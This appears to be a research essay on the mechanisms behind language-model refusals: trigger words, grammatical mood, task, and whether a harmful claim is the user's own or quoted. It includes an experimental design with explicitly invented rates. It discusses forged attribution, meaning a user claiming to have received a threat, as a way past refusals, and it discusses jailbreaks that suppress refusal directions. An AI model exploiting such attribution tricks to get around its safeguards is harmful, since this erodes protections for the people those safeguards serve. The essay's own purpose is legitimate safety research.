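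The model may have been refusing what it took the user to be asking for, even though its refusal looks like a reaction to the word regardless of its role in the sentence. In a related test, Zhang and colleagues added such words to harmless prompts, and in nearly 99% of the resulting refusals, the model discussed the added word as part of the request. A model that can spot a stray word when asked about it may still treat the word as part of the request when answering.

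Content alone does not easily explain the difference between translation and part-of-speech labelling, although the two tasks may have used different texts. The grammar of a request also matters. *Mood Matters* (2026) found that strengthening an internal signal for the imperative form made a model refuse harmful prompts it had previously answered. Control tests showed no sign that the imperative form alone caused refusals of everyday requests, so refusal seems to need both a harmful topic and something that looks like a command.

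A smaller experiment found no such combination. *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger* crossed harmful and neutral topics with commands and plain statements in nine models. Grammatical form explained about eight times as much of the variation as topic did, and the two didn't interact. However, the direction came from pairs of phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", not from prompts that a model had refused or answered, and some of the models had no safety training at all. The direction probably measures how much a text resembles an instruction, so it is weak evidence about when a model refuses.

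A task also determines what the model has to write. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that models produce harmful text using partly different mechanisms from those they use to refuse, explain or detect it. "Harm" in these accounts could therefore mean harm in the text the model has read or in the reply it is about to write. Translating a harmful text involves both, while classifying it mostly involves the first.

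**Content and attribution.** The nearest published test varied the speaker's commitment to a harmful claim while keeping the claim the same. *Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) compared requests that presented the claim as a statement, as a question, which withholds commitment, or as a question followed by an affirmative answer, which restores it. Across 108 sets of requests, Qwen3.5-VL-27B refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the affirmed questions.

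The model's activations changed in a similar way. In 99 of 105 cases, turning the statement into a question lowered the score along the refusal direction, and affirming the question recovered an average of 63% of the drop. In 13 cases, the model refused the statement but not the question or the affirmed question. When Xu and colleagues shifted the activations for the affirmed question to match those for the statement, the model refused in 12 of these 13 cases. It refused in 11 when they applied only the part of the shift that undid the effect of the question, and in none when they applied only the rest.

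Affirming the question brought back some of the refusals. It should have brought back all of them if refusal depended only on the speaker's overall commitment, and none if refusal depended only on the grammar of the claim. Refusal may therefore depend partly on both, and *Mood Matters* also found grammatical form to be important. Adding any short reply after the question might also have had some effect, so a question answered "No" would be a useful comparison.

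The experiment doesn't involve anyone else's words. A user can avoid committing to a claim by asking a question or by quoting a neighbour, but only the quotation attributes the claim to someone else. No published study seems to have varied attribution while keeping the content, task and wording the same.

### Crossing harm with attribution

Such a test needs four prompts. In each, the user asks the model to translate a short note into French for their lawyer. The note says either "I will clean your windows" or "I will smash your windows", and the user introduces it with either "I sent my neighbour this note" or "My neighbour sent me this note". The four prompts contain almost the same words. The note is always in quotation marks, so the marks can't show whose statement it is. In this design, "asserted" means that the note is the user's own statement, and "quoted" means that it is the neighbour's.

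The result fits a simple equation,

refusal = a·harm + b·quoted + c·(harm × quoted)

where harm is 1 for the threat and 0 for the offer to clean, quoted is 1 for the neighbour's note and 0 for the user's, and refusal is the rise above the rate for the user's harmless note. The coefficient a is the effect of harm in the user's own note. The coefficient b is the effect of quotation on a harmless note, and c is the extent to which quotation changes the effect of harm.

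The following refusal rates are invented:

| | User's note | Neighbour's note |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 2% | 3% |
| Harmful | 60% | 25% |

Here a = 60 − 2 = 58 and b = 3 − 2 = 1. The refusal rate for the neighbour's threat is 23 points above the starting rate, so c = 23 − 58 − 1 = −36. Harm raises refusals by 58 points when the words are the user's and by only 22 when they are the neighbour's. If refusal depended on content alone, c would be zero and the model would refuse the neighbour's threat 61% of the time. The same would be true if refusal depended on both content and task, because the task never changes. In that case, repeating the test with part-of-speech labelling would change a but leave c at zero.

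A negative c could still be misleading if mentioning the neighbour makes the model less likely to refuse any note, harmful or harmless. The refusal rate for harmless notes is already close to zero and can hardly fall, so the whole effect would show up in the harmful row and look like an interaction. Converting the rates to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), reduces this problem by stretching the scale near zero. In the invented example, c is still about −1.9 in log-odds. Scores along the refusal direction would be better still, because they have no lower limit.

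The same comparison works on the activations themselves. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the activation for a neutral word from the activation for a harmful word in the same prompt, which cancels whatever the two prompts share. Doing this for each person's note and taking the difference gives a vector version of c:

I = [h(threat, neighbour) − h(offer, neighbour)] − [h(threat, user) − h(offer, user)]

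If I reduces the harmfulness score at the end of the note, the model represents a quoted threat as less harmful. If I reduces only the refusal score at the end of the prompt, attribution leaves the model's estimate of harm unchanged and acts later, as persona seems to.

Quotation marks could distort the harmfulness score. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured harm directions at the last token of the instruction in models from 75 training runs. In 71 of the runs, the identity of that token explained the scores. An experiment comparing quoted with unquoted text might therefore measure only the effect of a closing quotation mark. All four prompts here should end with the note, so that they share the same final word and punctuation mark.

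A few additions would make the result easier to interpret:

- **Who sent the note?** The experimenter should ask the model this in a separate chat. If it can't answer, a c of zero shows only that the model misread the prompt.
- **Other wordings.** Some prompts should report the threat indirectly, and some should mention the neighbour without making the note the neighbour's, as in "My neighbour sent me flowers. I sent this note."
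- **Working instructions.** Attribution doesn't make a usable recipe for harm any safer, so c should be close to zero for such texts in a well-designed system.
- **Repeated answers.** Each prompt needs many samples to average out chance.

Even a clear interaction would not show whether the model uses an attribution signal or some other consequence of the wording. To test causation, an experimenter could find the direction that separates the user's notes from the neighbour's, using only harmless notes so that differences in harm can't affect it. They could then steer the activations over the neighbour's threat toward "the user's own". If the refusal decision depends on attribution, the refusal rate should rise from 25% toward 60%. The rate for the harmless note should stay near 3%, since a rise there would mean that the direction increases refusal in general. Steering should also change the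 model's answer about who sent the note from the neighbour to the user, while random directions that disturb the model equally should have little effect.

Copying activations between prompts would be a useful check on the steering result. The experimenter would take the activations from the user's threat and copy only their component along the attribution direction into the neighbour's threat. If this raised refusals about as much as copying the full activations over the note, attribution would account for most of the difference in refusals between the two prompts.

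### Would a link to attribution be an improvement?

Suppose the test found the invented result. A person who received a threat and wants it translated for a lawyer would get help 75% of the time, instead of the 40% she would get if the model treated the words as her own. Someone who wrote the threat could get the same improvement by claiming to have received it. The model receives only the text, and nothing in it shows which of them is telling the truth.

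How much harm a false attribution can do depends on the content. A user who lies about the source of a threat to get it translated gains little more than a dictionary could provide, but one who does the same with working weapon instructions gains something more dangerous, which would be just as dangerous if the attribution were true. The risk from forged attribution is therefore limited if the model gives weight to attribution only for threats, insults and hateful claims, and not for instructions. This would be difficult to do with a single direction in the activations. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of harm while refusal directions are more uniform, which suggests that attribution would have to act at the harmfulness stage to affect different harms differently.

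There is also a case against giving attribution much weight, even for offensive text. Chu and colleagues point out that courts have prosecuted people for translating extremist material, so a translator who doesn't endorse a text can still be responsible for passing it on. An attribution signal would carry no information about where the translation will go.

The signal is even easier to forge if it comes from style. Role probes responded more to how a text sounded than to its tags, at least along the directions the probes measured. A refusal mechanism that relied on a similar signal might be less likely to refuse a user's own threat if it was written like a court document. It might also refuse an innocent request to summarize a web page that contained abuse written in the style of a user's message. Such refusals are a realistic worry, because Zhang and colleagues found that a single misplaced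 word was enough to cause refusals.

Provenance is harder to fake when software records it. A program that retrieves a web page can mark the text as retrieved, not typed by the user, in a way that the page's author can't change. This would help with harmless questions that models refuse because a retrieved passage is harmful, but not with the neighbour's note, which the user types in either case.

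Some training methods could weaken attribution's effect on refusal. *HARC* (2026) fine-tunes a model to couple its harmfulness and refusal directions, on the grounds that jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals) suppress these directions before the model starts its reply. If the harmfulness signal is the same for a threat and for a court's quotation of it, tighter coupling could make the model refuse the court's text more often. The abstract reports no loss of general capabilities, but tests of those capabilities may contain few requests that quote harmful text.

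Reasoning models can consider attribution in text that people can inspect. When Reblitz-Richardson supplied gpt-oss-20b with reasoning that treated seven harmless requests as harmful, the model refused all seven, so what such a model writes before answering can change its decision. A model could write down who seems to have sent the note, the evidence for that, and what harm would result if the claim were false. A user could still mislead the model, but a developer reading the reasoning could see which claim it had relied on.
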